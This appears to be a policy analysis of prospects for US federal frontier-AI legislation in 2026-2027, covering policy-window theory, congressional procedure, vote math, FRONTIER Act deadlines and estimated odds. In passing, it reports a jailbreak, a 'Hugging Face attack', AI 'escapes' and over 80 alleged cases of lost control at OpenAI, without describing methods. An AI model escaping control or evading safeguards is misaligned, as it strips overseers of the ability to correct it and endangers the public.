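In the 1980s the political scientist John Kingdon argued that governments change policy when three "streams" that usually develop separately come together, a moment he called a "policy window." Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes the streams as a problem that policymakers recognize, a workable proposal, and a favorable political climate.

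His theory fits 2026 fairly well. The Mythos announcement and the Hugging Face attack made the problem hard to ignore. A proposal was already available, because Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had released their first draft on June 4, before the attack and seven weeks before they introduced the FRONTIER Act. The November election then improved the political climate for regulation. But an open policy window doesn't guarantee a law, because Trump can still veto whatever Congress passes.

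Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, defines "focusing events" as sudden, rare events that cause harm or suggest that greater harm may follow. Policymakers and the public learn of them at about the same time. Birkland (2018) argues that Kingdon's idea of these events was too broad.

The Hugging Face attack comes close to Birkland's definition of a focusing event, although nobody was hurt. Public pressure cannot explain the June export-control order, because officials heard privately of the jailbreak that led to it and acted before the public knew. The jailbreak therefore doesn't fit the definition. Birkland's theory explains Congress, whose members respond to voters, better than it explains an executive that acts on confidential warnings.

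Interest groups often try to expand or contain an issue after a focusing event, according to Birkland's *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998). Both reactions followed in 2026. Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax, while a new group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign, modeled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement, to halt frontier AI development, the Associated Press reports.

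Birkland's *After Disaster* covers four kinds of disaster, including oil spills. The best-known American spill suggests how long Congress can take to act even when a disaster creates an opportunity to legislate. The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in March 1989, and the president signed the Oil Pollution Act about 17 months later, in August 1990. Congress had already argued over oil spill liability for more than a decade before the accident. Seventeen months after the Hugging Face attack would be December 2027. One case is only a rough guide, and an AI disaster that killed people could produce a much faster response.

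If AI escapes become routine news, each new one may also attract less attention and have less effect, even as the models involved become more dangerous. California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 cases of lost control.

### When legislators moved first

California's SB 53 is the clearest exception to the usual order. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, about six months before the Mythos announcement, and no AI disaster had prompted it. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, could build on the one Newsom had vetoed a year earlier. Democrats controlled both the legislature and the governorship, and ordinary bills in California need only a simple majority in each house.

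Unlike Birkland's account of focusing events, Kingdon's theory can accommodate this case, because expert warnings can also turn a risk into a recognized problem. But legislating before an incident had a drawback, since California's law did not cover the Hugging Face attack. The usual order then returned, and Newsom issued an executive order before the legislature had made any amendments.

Congress has also moved ahead of the president on chips. A House committee voted for tighter controls in January 2026, the same month the Commerce Department loosened them. The executive therefore tends to move first when the president wants action. Otherwise, legislators have to start the process, and it is slower.

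### Where bills stop

A bill can fail because too many committees have jurisdiction over it. The Great American AI Act began as a 269-page draft covering subjects from school lessons to frontier safety. As a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it into 11 bills, according to Saxena. The safety provisions went to the Energy and Commerce Committee as the FRONTIER Act. The House Science Committee approved the bills assigned to it over the summer, but none of them had reached the House floor by September 17. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow."

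Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, has proposed a select committee to bring together the Senate's work on AI. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee until January, said taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Some incoming Democratic committee leaders in the House have lobbied against a similar House panel, Lau and colleagues report. A new committee would need months to hire staff, so it might slow the first bill even if it helped with later ones.

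A bill that clears committee may never get a floor vote, because party leaders decide which bills reach the floor. Senate time is scarce because opponents can take up days with the procedure for ending debate. A bipartisan antitrust bill aimed at large technology companies had cleared its committee but never got a Senate vote in 2022.

Senators Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, want faster votes on bipartisan bills that committees have approved. Such a bill would need two-thirds of the Senate to pass, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid*. A bill with that much support could already overcome a filibuster, so the proposal would save time without reducing the number of votes needed.

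The Senate's 60-vote rule stopped two relevant bills in 2026. In July, a 50-to-46 vote to begin debate on the annual defense bill fell ten votes short, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In September, Democrats used the rule to block a House-passed bill on data centers' energy costs because they thought it did too little, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* (2026). From January, Republicans will be the minority and can use the same rule against Democratic bills.

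Legislators often try to get around these obstacles by attaching a measure to a bill that Congress has to pass, usually the defense bill. But leaders can remove the measure during negotiations. In December 2025 they left out both the preemption of state AI laws and the GAIN AI Act on chip sales, according to MeriTalk's *NDAA Drops AI Moratorium, TMF Renewal, but Packs Major Cyber Provisions*.

### The votes in the next Congress

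Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in January, including independents who vote with them. The table assumes that every member votes and no Democrat defects.

| Goal | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 of 435 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 of 100 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | 259 | 31 |
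| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 56 | 11 |

Democrats need the votes of about 9% of Senate Republicans to end debate. To override a veto, they need 25% of Senate Republicans and about 18% of House Republicans. Three House races were unsettled in the count by Lau and colleagues, so the number of House Republicans needed could fall to 28. Only eight Republicans were founding members of the House caucus on AI safety.

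Absences affect the two Senate votes differently. Ending debate takes 60 votes no matter how many senators attend, so it becomes harder when supporters are absent. A veto override takes two-thirds of those who vote, so an opponent's absence can lower the number of votes needed. If 95 senators voted, for example, 64 votes would be enough.

The permitting law, which Trump signed, shows how hard it is to override a veto. Even with support from both parties, it passed two votes short of a two-thirds majority in the Senate and 35 short in the House.

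Democrats can use budget reconciliation to pass tax and spending changes with a simple majority in the Senate instead of 60 votes. Leaders of the tax-writing committees want to reduce tax breaks for AI equipment and data centers, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. But reconciliation excludes provisions with little direct effect on the budget, so it would be a poor way to pass rules on audits or emergency orders. Trump could also veto the bill.

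### Legal time and technical time

The table applies the deadlines in the July 2026 U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act as if Trump had signed it on March 1, 2027. That would be fast, because the current bill lapses in January and sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Even Senator Chris Van Hollen, who made AI part of his unsuccessful campaign to replace Schumer as Democratic leader, pledged only to pursue basic safety legislation within 100 days, or by about mid-April.

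| Date | What the law would require or allow |
|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | The Secretary of Commerce gains the power to issue emergency orders |
| August 28, 2027 | Rules on safety frameworks and outside assessors are due, along with a channel for incident reports |
| About March 1, 2028 | Large developers must publish frameworks, hire auditors and register |
| August 28, 2028 | The largest developers must hire an independent verification organization (IVO), if Commerce licenses the first one on August 28, 2027 |
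| About February 28, 2029 | Last date for the first IVO reports under the same assumption |

The first required IVO report could arrive a month after the next president takes office. An administration that disliked the law could delay the report further by licensing the first IVO late, since that license starts the one-year deadline for hiring.

The 180 days that the FRONTIER Act allows for rules also look optimistic. The Commerce Department had not finished the reporting rule under Biden's order almost 15 months after he signed it, even though the department already had staff. The FRONTIER Act would give the work to a new office, which the bill creates in a single line of its definitions, according to the post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The office would need to hire experts, publish drafts and answer comments before issuing final rules.

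The methods assessors are supposed to use may take even longer. In its commentary on OpenAI's June plan, the Institute for Security and Technology argues that tests for loss of control and a supply of certified assessors do not yet exist and will take several years to build. It warns against displacing state laws before the federal replacement works. If the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause took effect on the day of signing, developers could go a year without a binding state or federal duty to publish a safety framework. Congress could prevent this by starting preemption only when the federal duties begin.

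A developer could complete three consecutive 100-day training runs, of the kind described in the first section, between the signing and the first required frameworks. It could also release several models in that time.

This delay matters more the faster AI advances. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless development is deliberately slowed. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If that happened, AI would reach that level before a single framework was due.

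In a November 2026 debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a much later median date for full automation, 2040. On that timetable, Congress could watch the first audits and amend the law several times to correct mistakes. But Erdil also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert, so even on his forecast there is a substantial risk that the rules would come too late.

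The emergency power is the part of the bill best suited to a short timeline because it does not depend on the rules. The Secretary would have to consult the new under secretary but could fill that position without a Senate vote. But until audits were working, the Secretary would have to learn of a danger from existing government testers, the companies themselves or press reports. Congress could shorten the period of relying on these sources by requiring incident reports to an existing agency from the first day.

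### What could happen next

Published odds on federal AI legislation are scarce and old. In early June 2026, traders on the prediction market Polymarket gave a 9% chance that an AI safety bill would become law before 2027, according to ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*. Traders on Kalshi, another prediction market, gave 17% odds on a somewhat different question, but they had bet only about $7,100 on it in total (ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?*). Both prices predate the Hugging Face attack and the election. Forecasts about Congress can also be badly wrong, as TD Cowen's was for the permitting bill.

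The percentages below are judgments, not published forecasts. The outcomes can occur together, but a federal audit law would rule out the last one.

| Outcome by the end of 2027 | Main condition | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| Chip provisions become law with a defense bill | Congress passes the final text without removing them | 85% |
| Congress holds hearings on AI safety incidents | Democratic committee chairs schedule them | Over 95% |
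| A federal audit law for frontier developers | At least four Republican senators and Trump accept it | 25% |
| A new federal order restricts a frontier model | An incident or test result alarms officials | 50% |
| A state passes a stricter frontier law | A legislature and governor agree, and Congress does not preempt it | 85% |
| No binding federal safety law for frontier models | The parties or the president cannot agree | 70% |

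Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the three chip measures have largely survived the stage when House and Senate negotiators combine their defense bills, which is when the White House often asks for changes. The final bill still needs some Democratic votes in the Senate. Trump vetoed the annual defense bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him nine days later, so a veto would not necessarily stop the chip measures.

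Oversight hearings need neither Republican votes nor Trump's signature. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review. Companies can decline the request now, but from January the committees can subpoena records and executives. Hearings could supply the evidence for a law, though members could also use them mainly to embarrass Trump over Nvidia, which would make Republican support harder to win.

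Congress may pass a law requiring audits. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates both support disclosure and third-party audits. Cruz has said he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk. Trump might accept a law he could present as codifying his September accord, which already includes outside auditors. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggests that Democrats align their proposals with the White House's March framework, which covers child protection and electricity costs. Doing so could win votes, but it could also involve more committees.

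Preemption is the hardest part of such a deal. A law limited to audits and incident reports might pass more easily, but Republicans would give up their main bargaining chip by leaving preemption for later. An audit law becomes more likely if Obernolte and Trahan agree on a text early in 2027.

**Emergency action.** The administration can send another export-control letter without Congress. It is more likely to do so if officials believe a released model can cause serious harm and its developer refuses to withdraw it. Informal pressure may make a formal order unnecessary, as when OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A court could weaken these letters by ruling that remote use of a model is not an export, but no such case is known to be pending.

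California is the most likely state to act, because its legislators have detailed amendments to consider. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, their first majority since 2011, and they won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, according to Lau and colleagues. A new attorney general can sue a developer under an existing consumer protection law, as California's attorney general did, without waiting for the legislature. State action could also help a federal bill pass, because companies facing several different laws would have more reason to accept national rules.

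Congress may deadlock over AI legislation. Democrats agree that AI needs guardrails but disagree about their form. National Law Review describes proposals ranging from technical standards to a federal charter like a bank's, and expects attention to turn quickly to the 2028 presidential election. Congress may therefore have less than its full two-year term to pass a major law, with the best chance in 2027. Without a law, the executive would keep deciding case by case. A serious incident could break the deadlock, but legislators would then have to write or revise the rules during an emergency.
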